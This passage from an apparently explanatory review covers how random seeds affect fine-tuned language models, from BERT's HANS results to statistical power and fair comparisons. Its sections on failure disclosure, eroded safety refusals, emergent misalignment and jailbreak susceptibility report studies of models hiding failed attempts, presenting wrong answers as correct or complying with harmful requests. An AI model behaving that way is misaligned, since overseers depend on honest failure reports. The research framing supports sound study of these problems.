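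A more fragile model could plausibly vary more between fine-tuning seeds. In the formula for forgetting, the damage is the squared distance times the curvature, divided by two. If this product varies by 10% between seeds, a model whose pretraining loss rises by 0.5 on average would have a spread of 0.05 in that loss, while a model whose loss rises by 0.1 would have a spread of 0.01. But this applies to the abilities that fine-tuning damages, and scores on the fine-tuning task could remain just as consistent.

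The available evidence is indirect. Kwok and colleagues tentatively link the larger loss barriers at later checkpoints of MultiBERT and OLMo to catastrophic overtraining, but barriers are weak evidence of how widely scores spread.

Yang and Park fine-tuned seven checkpoints with 14 seeds each, and the results varied widely only for checkpoints close to the threshold for generalising. Results from the worst checkpoints also varied little, so consistency wasn't a sign of a good starting point. All seven checkpoints had the same amount of pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer pretraining would change the spread.

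Springer and colleagues ran three fine-tuning seeds per checkpoint, which is enough to reduce the noise in an average but too few to compare how much results vary across seeds. A proper test would need many seeds on both short and long pretraining runs, with the same final learning rate.

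## Can a model's behaviour change while its accuracy holds still?

Models from different fine-tuning runs can score almost the same on an ordinary test but behave very differently in ways the test doesn't measure. The variation tends to be largest in behaviours that neither the training examples nor the reward determines.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the fine-tuning seed. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI questions. Pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average, so independent errors could produce a standard deviation in accuracy of up to about 0.19 points. With that standard deviation, the best and worst of 100 equally good models would differ by about 0.9 points, which is most of the 1.2-point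 range observed.

The same models differed far more on the word-overlap pairs in HANS. When the first sentence implied the second, every model scored at least 93%. When it didn't, scores ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If errors were independent, scores would vary that much only on a test of about 14 questions, but HANS has thousands.

The table shows the results for the five types of pair in which the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Guessing would score 50%.

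| Sentence type | Lowest | Average | Highest | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 |

Some models got none of the swapped pairs right, and one got two-thirds of them right. In the last row, nearly every model wrongly concluded from "The senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers, so agreement between seeds can mean that every run has learned the same mistake.

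McCoy and colleagues think the variation probably comes from what D'Amour and colleagues later called underspecification. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues used the same 100 models when they found two loss basins in BERT.

Repeating the pretraining would probably add to the variation, as McCoy and colleagues expected, but not by much. In the larger BERT, the pretraining seed accounted for about 16% of the variance on HANS, which would widen the spread by only about 9%.

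### Reporting a failed attempt

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in models that write out their reasoning in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*. They measured failure disclosure, the share of failed attempts in which the model's text acknowledges the failure. In the remaining failed attempts, the model either stops without comment or presents a wrong answer as correct. They excluded responses cut off by the length limit.

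The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. A program can check every answer. In one example, a model wrote that 18 − 5 − 3 = 10 and declared success, but then submitted an answer that equals 15.

They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 worked examples, 135 of which ended by reporting failure. The model then disclosed 68% of its failures on a fixed set of test problems. Next, they trained it for 300 steps with reinforcement learning. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of four problems, and training made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. The reward depended only on solving the problem, so nothing directly rewarded disclosure. The seed set the order of the problems and the random choice of words in the answers.

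Across 20 such runs from the same starting model, the share of problems solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while disclosure (how often the model reported failure) ranged from 26% to 90%. Average disclosure was 63%, close to the starting model's level, with ten runs above that level and ten below. Solve rate and disclosure were almost uncorrelated across runs (−0.03).

The table compares these runs with the other main experiments. Spreads are in percentage points.

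| Model and task | Runs | Disclosure | Solved | Spread in disclosure | Spread in solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% | 18.5 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, second set | 20 | 17–90% | 53–74% | 22.0 | 6.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% | 25.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% | 34.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% | 28.1 | 12.2 |
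| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% | 23.8 | 10.6 |

The two larger models are weaker examples of behaviour changing while accuracy stays steady, because their solve rates also varied widely. The setup also differed for the 32-billion-parameter model, which was prompted to report failures instead of being trained on examples of failure reports. Feng and colleagues treat both experiments as evidence that the instability can persist in larger models, but draw no conclusion about how it changes with size.

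Some of the variation comes from wording. The main measure searches for phrases such as "unable to find", so a model that starts describing its failures differently can appear to have stopped reporting them. With the broadest set of detectors, the spread in the first row falls from 18.5 to 11.3 points, which is still more than twice the spread in the solve rate.

The 20 test problems were ones on which the starting model had failed and disclosed the failure, but this selection doesn't explain the result. On a wider set of 100 problems, disclosure still ranged from 13% to 93% across runs. The solve rate on those problems had a spread of 4.5 points, which is what sampling noise would produce with 100 problems, so there is no sign that some runs were better at Countdown than others.

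The differences weren't always large. Disclosure varied by only 4.7 points across eight runs with PPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. Tests with models from other families, including Gemma and Phi, didn't show the same broad variation either, but each had only three runs.

It is also unclear whether the differences last. In the main experiment the spread grew from 6 points at step 15 to 14 at step 150 and 18.5 at step 300, and a run's rank at step 150 hardly predicted its rank at step 300. Feng and colleagues continued three of the small Qwen runs to step 600, and disclosure on the main measure was then 4%, 0% and 0%. Some of the spread at step 300 may therefore come from runs losing the behaviour at different speeds. But at step 600 disclosure still ranged from 0% to 92% across five runs of the 7-billion-parameter model.

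### The same batch, split differently

A graphics processor may not have enough memory for a whole batch, so software often processes it in smaller groups and adds up the gradients. In exact arithmetic, the size of the groups makes no difference. On a real computer it changes the rounding. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the batch of 32 answers the same and varied only the split:

| Answers per group | Groups | Disclosure | Solved |
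|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 18.6% | 46.3% |
| 2 | 16 | 51.9% | 35.4% |
| 4 | 8 | 83.6% | 43.5% |
| 8 | 4 | 78.7% | 41.2% |
| 16 | 2 | 84.8% | 36.5% |
| 32 | 1 | 64.4% | 32.7% |

Five repeats of a run with identical settings matched bit for bit, so the differences in the table must come from the change in split, the only thing that varied.

The six disclosure rates have a standard deviation of about 25 points, and the solve rates about 5 points. With new seeds, the standard deviations were 18.5 and 4.7 points. Six runs are too few to show that rounding matters more than the seed, but it clearly can matter about as much. The AQLoRA experiments gave the same result for scores in supervised fine-tuning, though with far smaller spreads.

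Reinforcement learning gives a rounding difference an extra way to grow, because the model trains on its own answers. In these runs, both copies gave identical answers at the first step, but the updates that followed differed slightly. Once such a difference changes a single word in a later answer, the copies are learning from different text, which has an effect similar to changing the training data.

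### Restarting halfway through

The differences can also begin later in training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of several runs at step 150 or 240, including the weights, Adam's averages and the position in the data. They then continued training from each saved state ten times, up to step 300, changing only the random choices of words in future answers.

In the most variable of eight such tests, disclosure after the ten continuations ranged from 11% to 88%. That case was exceptional, as the median standard deviation within a test was 10 points, about half the spread of the 20 complete runs. The standard deviations ranged from 7 to 27 points. Four of the eight tests also measured how often the model, after failing, produced a fixed neutral sentence instead of an admission.

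In the widest case, the ten continuations also varied in accuracy, solving between 46% and 72% of 100 problems. Disclosure varied far more, even though all ten shared half of their training.

Another experiment tested where in an answer the runs begin to differ. In the training examples, a failure report began with a new paragraph. Feng and colleagues cut off failed attempts just before a report could begin, inserted a paragraph break and let the models continue. This raised disclosure in the main set of runs and reduced its spread from 15.6 to 6.9 points. Adding a statement that the answer was wrong didn't reduce the spread further.

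The runs therefore seem to differ partly in how readily they start a report. But the paragraph break was a strong cue that the models would hardly ever have produced at that point themselves. The experiment also can't show whether a model that reported nothing had detected its error.

### A phrase with and without a rule

Feng and colleagues then tested whether admitting failure was a special case. They added the phrase "Thanks for the question" to a random half of the worked examples, so nothing in a problem indicated when to use it. At first, the model used the phrase in about half of its answers. After reinforcement learning, which neither rewarded nor punished the phrase, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs.

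In a second version, every problem ended with a marker, A or B, and the worked examples used the phrase after A but never after B. The reward still did not depend on the phrase. This time, all 20 runs followed this A/B rule perfectly at step 150. At step 300, 19 still did, and the other followed it 99.3% of the time.

An unrewarded behaviour can thus be almost perfectly repeatable if earlier training has firmly settled when it should occur. Behaviour that training specifies only loosely can vary, whether or not it matters to anyone. It is harmless if a model's pleasantries vary, but someone overseeing the model may depend on its failure reports.

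Arithmetic may be part of the explanation. Suppose training shifts the log-odds of a phrase by 1 in either direction. A phrase with a probability of 50% then moves to 27% or 73%, while one with a probability of 99.9% can fall only to 99.7%. A clear rule pushes probabilities close to 0% or 100%, where the same shift has little visible effect.

Wording also seems to affect the spread, so how firmly training specifies a behaviour isn't the full explanation. Feng and colleagues also replaced the failure report with one of four fixed sentences, each playing the same part in training, and did 20 runs with each. The two sentences that admitted failure had spreads of 14.1 and 22.9 points. Of the two unrelated to failure, a line about a copper kettle had a spread of 8.8 points and "Roses are red, violets are blue" had 17.2.

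When an answer is wrong, this kind of training lowers the probability of all its words, including an honest report at the end. This doesn't seem to be the main cause of the variation either. Removing the penalty from failed answers didn't detectably reduce the variation, and it lowered the solve rate by about 6 points.

### A penalty for drifting

Rewarding failure reports can preserve them, but only if someone knows in advance which behaviour matters and can score it reliably. The model must also still report failure sometimes, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen something the model never does.

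Feng and colleagues tried a more general method, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. For each word or piece of a word in a failed but properly formatted answer, they added a penalty to the loss:

β (eʳ − r − 1), where r = ln(p_start / p_now)

Here p_start is the probability the starting model gives to that token, p_now is the current model's probability, and β is 0.04. The penalty is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the starting model gives a token 50% and the current model gives it 25%, r is 0.69 and the expression in brackets is 0.31.

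| Model and task | Pairs of runs | Spread in disclosure without the penalty | With the penalty | Change in solve rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 18.9 | 8.9 | −6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 34.9 | about 10 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 28.1 | 9.0 | +6.9 |

The penalty made disclosure much more consistent in all three experiments, but it also made the small models solve fewer problems. The larger model solved more, and its average disclosure rose from 32% to 80%. Feng and colleagues tested only one larger model on one task, so they don't conclude that larger models in general avoid the loss of accuracy.

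The penalty reduces the spread between runs partly by slowing learning. The spread grows during training, so anything that slows learning will also make the runs look more alike. At step 150, the small model without the penalty had about the same solve rate as the penalised one at step 300, but its spread was 13.9 points, compared with 8.9 for the penalised runs. The penalised spread is still 36% lower, so slower learning accounts for only about half of the reduction.

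In runs that had used the penalty from the start, keeping it on after step 150 roughly halved the spread among later continuations compared with switching it off. It is unclear whether introducing the penalty only at step 150 had any effect.

It may be hard to get the penalty's benefit without lowering the solve rate. Applying the penalty only to the few words around the report didn't detectably help, though this covered less than 5% of the text. Applying it only to the reasoning before the report, where the model also learns to solve the problems, gave nearly all the benefit and the full loss in solve rate.

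### Safety after supervised fine-tuning

Seeds can also affect safety when a model learns only by imitating written examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general sets of instructions and answers. They trained LoRA adapters for five passes over the data, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured each model's "harmfulness", the share of requests it fulfilled.

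Fine-tuning made every combination more harmful, although the versions of the data used left out safety-related questions. The size of the increase varied with the seed. The variation was widest for Llama after four passes over one data set, where harmfulness ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds.

Noise could explain much of that range. If five models were equally harmful, independent variation across 440 requests would typically put their highest and lowest results up to 4.6 points apart. The 9-point gap is about twice as large, but it is the widest of 40 comparisons (two models, two data sets, five checkpoints and two settings for how randomly the model chooses words). Fraser and colleagues didn't report accuracy on the fine-tuning data, so we can't tell from their experiment whether harmfulness varied more than accuracy.

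A single model can also answer the same request differently from one attempt to the next. Fraser and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that first criticised a request for racist abuse and then complied on another attempt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that 5% to 12% of refusal decisions changed across repeated tests of an unchanged model, even when it always chose the most likely word. Some of these changes were errors by the automated judge. Anyone comparing seeds therefore needs to test each model several times, or they may mistake this variation for an effect of training.

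Emergent misalignment is a more extreme change in behaviour, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and compared them with models fine-tuned on secure code. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and the other seven with neither.

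The three mixed results are less contradictory than they sound, because scores moved in the same direction with both seeds in all three models. The seed may therefore have changed the size of the effect more than whether it occurred. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, alignment scores fell by 0.99 points out of 10 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, but only the second fall was statistically significant.

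Schreiber and Goldstein also found that behaviour can change after a model has nearly learned the task. In the cases where misalignment appeared, the models had learned on average 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before the misalignment became significant. In most cases, stopping early would therefore have avoided the problem with little loss in task learning.

Attempts to find a better-behaved solution at the same loss sometimes fail. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong run that had a similar or lower training loss and was better aligned in general.

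### Cognitive biases and the pretrained model

Much of a model's behaviour stays the same when the fine-tuning seed changes. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) examined 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to one described as having a 10% death rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds per combination. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, with negative scores meaning the opposite of the usual human bias.

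Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model had more similar overall patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretrained model, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, and 0.014 when they grouped them at random. They found the same ordering in six models that other people had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral.

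A score of 0.104 is still low. The bias patterns of two models were on average only about 12% further apart when the models came from different pretrained models than when they came from the same one. Individual biases could still change considerably with the seed, as the table shows for the two most variable biases in each of two combinations. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Model and data | Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
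|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Preferring the status quo | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Giving more weight to negative information | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | MMLU accuracy | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| T5, Flan | Overvaluing what one owns | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| T5, Flan | Favouring one's own group | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| T5, Flan | MMLU accuracy | 51% | 51% | 51% |

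Someone who fine-tuned OLMo once could conclude that it prefers the status quo or that it prefers change, depending on the seed. Most of the other biases varied much less between seeds. MMLU also looks especially steady because it averages over many subjects. When Itzhak and colleagues split it into 17 subject groups, the group scores varied only slightly less between seeds than the bias scores did.

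Their conclusion that biases come mainly from pretraining should also be read narrowly. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and training text, so comparing them doesn't show how much a new pretraining seed would change. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds across 150 models. The pattern of which harmful prompts got past a model's refusals was nearly identical when only the fine-tuning seed changed (a correlation of 0.984) and less similar between pretraining runs on the same data (0.811). That study's fine-tuning data taught refusal directly, which may be why a new fine-tuning seed made so little difference.

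## When does a difference between two methods mean anything?

A gap between two methods' scores is evidence that one is better only if two batches of runs of the same method would rarely differ by as much, and if both methods had the same number of chances to score well, such as tuning trials. With one run of each method, only a very large gap can meet the first condition. Papers often say too little about tuning for readers to check the second.

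### The best of many runs

Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT repeatedly, changing only the random seeds, and compared their best runs with published scores for newer models. On MRPC, earlier papers had reported 88.0 and 90.7 for the same BERT. The best of the 625 new runs scored 91.4, ahead of RoBERTa and ALBERT (both 90.9) and XLNet (89.2), whose developers had all improved on BERT's pretraining. On CoLA, the best BERT run scored 67.6, compared with 63.6 for XLNet.

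This comparison is unfair to the newer models, and Dodge and colleagues expected that new seeds would raise their scores too. The lead over RoBERTa on MRPC is also only half a point, or about two of the 409 validation examples. But a milder version of the same unfairness is easy to introduce by accident, because the best of several runs is nearly always above average. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap depends only on the spread and the number of runs:

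| Runs | Expected lead of the best run over the mean, in spreads | In points, if the spread is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

If a team runs its own method ten times and compares the best run with one run of a baseline, it will find an average gain of 2.3 points even if the method has no effect.

When some runs fail, scores don't follow a bell curve, so Dodge and colleagues estimate the expected best from the observed scores. With N scores in ascending order, v₁ to v_N, the expected best of n runs is

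Σ vᵢ [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

The term in brackets is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n random draws. For scores of 68, 70, 71 and 75, the mean is 71 and the expected best of two is 72.4. In the BERT experiments, the expected best score was still rising at the largest number of runs. It was also higher when each run's validation score was checked ten times per pass instead of once at the end, since every check is another chance to record a high score.

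### How many runs a comparison needs

Comparing averages removes this bias, but averages are noisy too. If each method has a spread of σ and n runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By convention, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when the methods are equal. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it. Solving for n gives

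n ≈ 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

If the spread between runs is 1.5 points, detecting a 1-point difference between two methods takes about 36 runs of each, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 4. On RTE, the spread was still 2.7 points after Mosbach and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning recipe, so detecting a 1-point difference there would take 115 runs of each method.

The formula assumes that σ is known, which matters when n is small. With four runs of each method, you have to estimate σ from eight scores, and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.45 standard errors to allow for errors in that estimate. Four runs of each method detect a 3-point difference about 65% of the time, and six runs detect it 88% of the time. With three runs of each, a two-sided rank test can't reach the 5% level, because the p-value is 0.1 even if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

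*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between its method and the baselines in one noisy test environment when it used five seeds per method, but a clear difference with fifteen (p < 0.002 against every baseline). In a simulation where the baselines' worst-case results were 1.5 times as large as the new method's, five seeds detected the difference 33% of the time, ten seeds 69% and fifteen 84%. Finding no significant difference with five seeds is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equal.

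In the best-known study of such errors, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the variation in five tasks, including fine-tuning BERT on RTE and SST-2, and used it to simulate comparisons. Under one rule they tested, a method counts as better if it leads by about twice the spread in scores between runs, the size of a typical published improvement. With one run per method, this rule produced a false improvement about 10% of the time and missed a real one about 75% of the time. Averaging 50 runs reduced the false improvements to under 5% but raised the misses to about 90%, because the rule still required the same lead even though the averages were precise enough to reveal much smaller differences.

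Bouthillier and colleagues prefer to pair up the runs of methods A and B and calculate the share of pairs in which A scores higher. They resample the pairs to get a confidence interval for that share, and call A better if the whole interval is above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. If A wins 22 of 29 pairs, the interval runs from roughly 60% to 91%, so A passes. If it wins 17, the interval starts near 41%, so A doesn't pass. This rule gave about 5% false positives and 30% false negatives. The 75% condition is lenient, though, because it requires only that a win rate of 75% remain possible.

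If scores are normally distributed, a method that truly beats another 75% of the time leads by about one standard deviation on average. Detecting this difference 95% of the time takes 29 runs of each method. The number rises to about 180 if the true win rate is 60%, and to about 720 if it is 55%.

### Comparing runs in pairs

If two runs share a source of luck, subtracting one score from the other removes it. When the scores in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is

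2σ² (1 − ρ)

The number of runs needed is proportional to 1 − ρ, so a correlation of ρ = 0.75 reduces it from 36 per method to 9.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) give an example from pretraining in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They tested whether a language model learns better if it first trains for 500 steps on strings of interleaved brackets. They used three seeds, each of which set the initial weights and data order for two 3-billion-parameter models, one trained with the bracket stage and one without.

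| Seed | Without brackets | With brackets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | 56.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 1.7 |

The gains have a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If the runs were unpaired, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of 0.31, so on these figures pairing needs about one-seventh as many runs for the same precision. The 95% interval for the gain is 1.5 to 2.1 points with pairing and 1.3 to 2.3 without it. The gain is clear either way, but pairing would matter if it were only 0.3 points. Three pairs are too few to establish how strongly the scores correlate.

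Pairing doesn't help when the effect itself varies between seeds. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the same three pairs gave changes of −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points. BLiMP scores also varied between checkpoints of a single run. In one smaller model, the bracket stage appeared to raise the score by 2.9 points at the last checkpoint, but the average change over six checkpoints was −0.3. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model size and data, and the sign of the BLiMP effect differed between the last checkpoint and the average in half of them, while the sign of the average effect on ten other benchmarks never did.

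Sharing a fine-tuning seed probably helps much less. In the RTE grid of Dodge and colleagues, the output-layer and data-order seeds on their own explained at most about 15% of the variance in total, and the effect of combining particular seeds may well change with a different method. At a correlation of 0.15, pairing would reduce the number of runs needed only from 36 to about 30. Still, pairing takes no extra compute, and Bouthillier and colleagues recommend it even when in doubt.

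*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests planning a paired comparison with a pilot of about ten seeds. The pilot gives an estimate, s, of the standard deviation of the differences, and the number of pairs needed is (1.96 + 0.84)² s²/δ², where δ is the smallest improvement worth having. With only ten pairs, the true standard deviation could be 1.8 times s, and the study would then need more than three times as many pairs as planned.

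Intervals for paired differences also help to distinguish a negligible effect from an uncertain one. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) tests geometric constraints on weights, including in two existing fine-tuning methods, StelLA and PSOFT. For StelLA, the interval for the change in score from a stricter constraint was −0.19 to 0.01, so any benefit is tiny. For PSOFT, the interval for the gain from a simpler constraint was −0.28 to 1.33, so the effect could be a slight loss or a useful improvement.

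A large test set doesn't reduce the number of training runs needed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, scores its models on 200 questions but treats the training seed as the unit of replication. Its test takes the difference between the two methods for each seed, flips the signs in every possible way and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. With five seeds there are 32 sets of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Five seeds therefore can't give a significant result at the 5% level on this test, even if they all favor the same method.

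### One checkpoint or the recipe behind it

"Method A beats method B" can be a claim about one pretrained checkpoint or about every checkpoint that the same pretraining recipe might produce. Sellam and colleagues call the first a claim about an artifact and the second a claim about a procedure. A claim about the artifact is enough for a company that will deploy only one checkpoint, but a researcher who wants to know whether a technique works on BERT-like models in general needs to make a claim about the procedure, which requires several pretraining runs.

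More fine-tuning seeds can't replace those pretraining runs. With P checkpoints and F fine-tuning runs of each, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_pre / P + σ²_fine / (P × F)

Increasing F shrinks only the second term. In Yang and Park's map experiment, the standard deviation was 3.6 points between typical checkpoints and 2.1 between fine-tuning runs of one checkpoint. A hundred fine-tuning runs of a single checkpoint would therefore estimate the recipe's average with a standard error of 3.6 points. Ten checkpoints with one run each would reduce that to 1.3, with a tenth of the fine-tuning. The difference between these two designs would be small on a test like ordinary MNLI, where the pretraining seed hardly matters. When two methods start from the same checkpoints, σ_pre is the standard deviation of the gain between checkpoints, which can be much smaller than that of the scores.

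The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues estimates the uncertainty from pretraining seeds and test examples together. It works as follows:

1. For each checkpoint and test example, average the results over the fine-tuning seeds.
2. Draw as many checkpoints as there are, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Draw a new test set from the existing examples in the same way.
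4. Calculate each method's average score on these draws, and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval, and the share that point the wrong way is the p-value.

In a paired design, both methods start from the same checkpoints, so step 2 uses one draw of checkpoints for both. In an unpaired design, each method has its own checkpoints and its own draw, but the test examples are still the same. If the baseline is a single published model, only the new method's checkpoints vary. The result then shows where the baseline falls within their distribution, but it doesn't show how much the baseline itself would vary.

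Sellam and colleagues used the method to study gender bias. Their models decided whom a pronoun referred to, and the bias score was the correlation between a model's choices and the real share of women in 60 occupations. Scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 MultiBERTs. They then continued pretraining each checkpoint on text with randomly swapped male and female pronouns, after which scores ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4. Because the ranges overlap, someone comparing one checkpoint of each kind could have seen bias fall, rise or barely change. In the paired analysis, however, the score fell by an average of 0.162, with a p-value of 0.001.

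They also pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text. Average bias was lower still, 0.192 against 0.256, but this comparison was unpaired, and the p-value was 0.132 when they resampled both the checkpoints and the 60 occupations. The p-value was 0.005 if they resampled only the checkpoints and 0.053 if they resampled only the occupations, so ignoring either source of uncertainty would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

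The Multi-Bootstrap needs a reasonable number of checkpoints, because its guarantee holds only as the numbers of seeds and examples grow. With three checkpoints, resampling understates the standard error from the seeds by about 18% on average.

The training data can limit a claim in the same way as the checkpoint. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) studies how a model can pick up another model's preferences from apparently unrelated text. Each condition has five fine-tuning seeds, which set the adapter's starting values and the data order, but all five use the same generated text, as the paper states. The confidence intervals therefore cover only the variation from retraining on that text, and a newly generated data set could give a different average.

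### Gains that shrank on repetition

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested small reasoning models from early 2025 on mathematics problems. They evaluated each model ten times on AIME'24, a 30-question competition where each right answer adds 3.3 percentage points. The random seed affected only the choice of words in the answers, because the models were already trained.

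In a retest, most of the gains from reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a popular starting model, were small or absent. The starting model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between evaluations. The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15%, but these models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% in the retest. Only DeepScaleR had significant gains across the benchmarks. It scored 37.0% on AIME'24 and 30.3% on AIME'25, where the starting model scored 22.3%.

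Gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better. OpenThinker, a model fine-tuned on worked solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that the reinforcement-learning gains aren't significant because they fall within the range of scores from the starting model's individual evaluations. That test is too strict for a score averaged over ten evaluations. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points on AIME'24 is about three standard errors, so randomness in the answers is unlikely to explain it. The retest covered only one trained copy of each model, so it can show that the released DeepScaleR is better than its starting model, but not how often the same recipe would produce such a gain.

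Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks comparing training recipes and data sets for Greek reasoning, with one run of each. They then repeated one recipe with new seeds, saw scores range over 7.7 points, and had to withdraw much of what they had written. The usual margin of error for a benchmark of that size was ±3.4 points, and they estimated the variation from training at roughly twice that. In standard deviations, the variation from training was 4.4 points and the sampling error was about 1.7. The 4.4 is a very rough estimate because it comes from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7, but even the low end is larger than the sampling error.

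Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, for a 90% chance of detection rather than 80%, they would need 11 seeds per recipe to confirm their largest difference between two runs, 6.3 points, and 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. They couldn't run that many, so five of their conclusions were left unsupported. One was that choosing training examples with well-structured reasoning improves the model. Training on the 15,607 best-structured examples gave a score of 69.5, and training on the same number chosen at random gave 69.0. They conclude that selection does nothing, but that claim is too strong. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 6.2, so selection could still help or hurt by several points.

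One difference in accuracy was statistically significant across the 15 versions of the Qwen model trained during the project. Six versions were trained only on examples with written reasoning, and nine had a second phase that added ordinary conversations. The first group averaged 73.6 and the second 66.7, and the version from the first group scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings. If the labels were random, a gap that large would occur with a probability of 0.0008. However, the versions also used different editions of the training data. Comparing only versions with the same edition gave a p-value of 0.125, but so few rearrangements of the labels were possible that it could not have gone below 0.0625. In another model, with one run per recipe, the recipe with the second phase scored higher.

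Part of the remaining gap reflects formatting. The two-phase models left out the requested answer line on 33–40% of questions, compared with 2–12% for most of the other models, and some of the answers they lost this way may have been right.

The main change in behaviour was much more robust than any of the accuracy results. The original model never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, while all three reseeded models almost always did, a difference large enough to establish without 36 runs. The typical length of their reasoning also stayed between 132 and 152 words.

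### Equal tuning

Trying many settings and keeping the best has the same effect as trying many seeds. Suppose that 20 learning rates are equally good and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. After one run at each, the best will look about 2.8 points better than average. If the baseline is run only at its default setting, this whole difference will be credited to the new method. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this false gain.

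Tuning also brings real gains, so a new method with carefully chosen settings can beat a baseline left at poor ones, even if the method itself is no better. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that several methods for stabilising BERT fine-tuning had little advantage once the plain baseline used a corrected optimiser.

A fair comparison gives each method the same number of trials, over a range that includes good values for it, and chooses among those trials using validation data. The same number of trials can still favor one method. Ten trials may be enough to tune a single learning rate but too few to tune four interacting settings, and a well-known baseline may start from defaults that other people have already tuned. Plotting each method's expected best score against the number of trials, using the formula from Dodge and colleagues, shows whether the ranking depends on how many trials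 each method gets.

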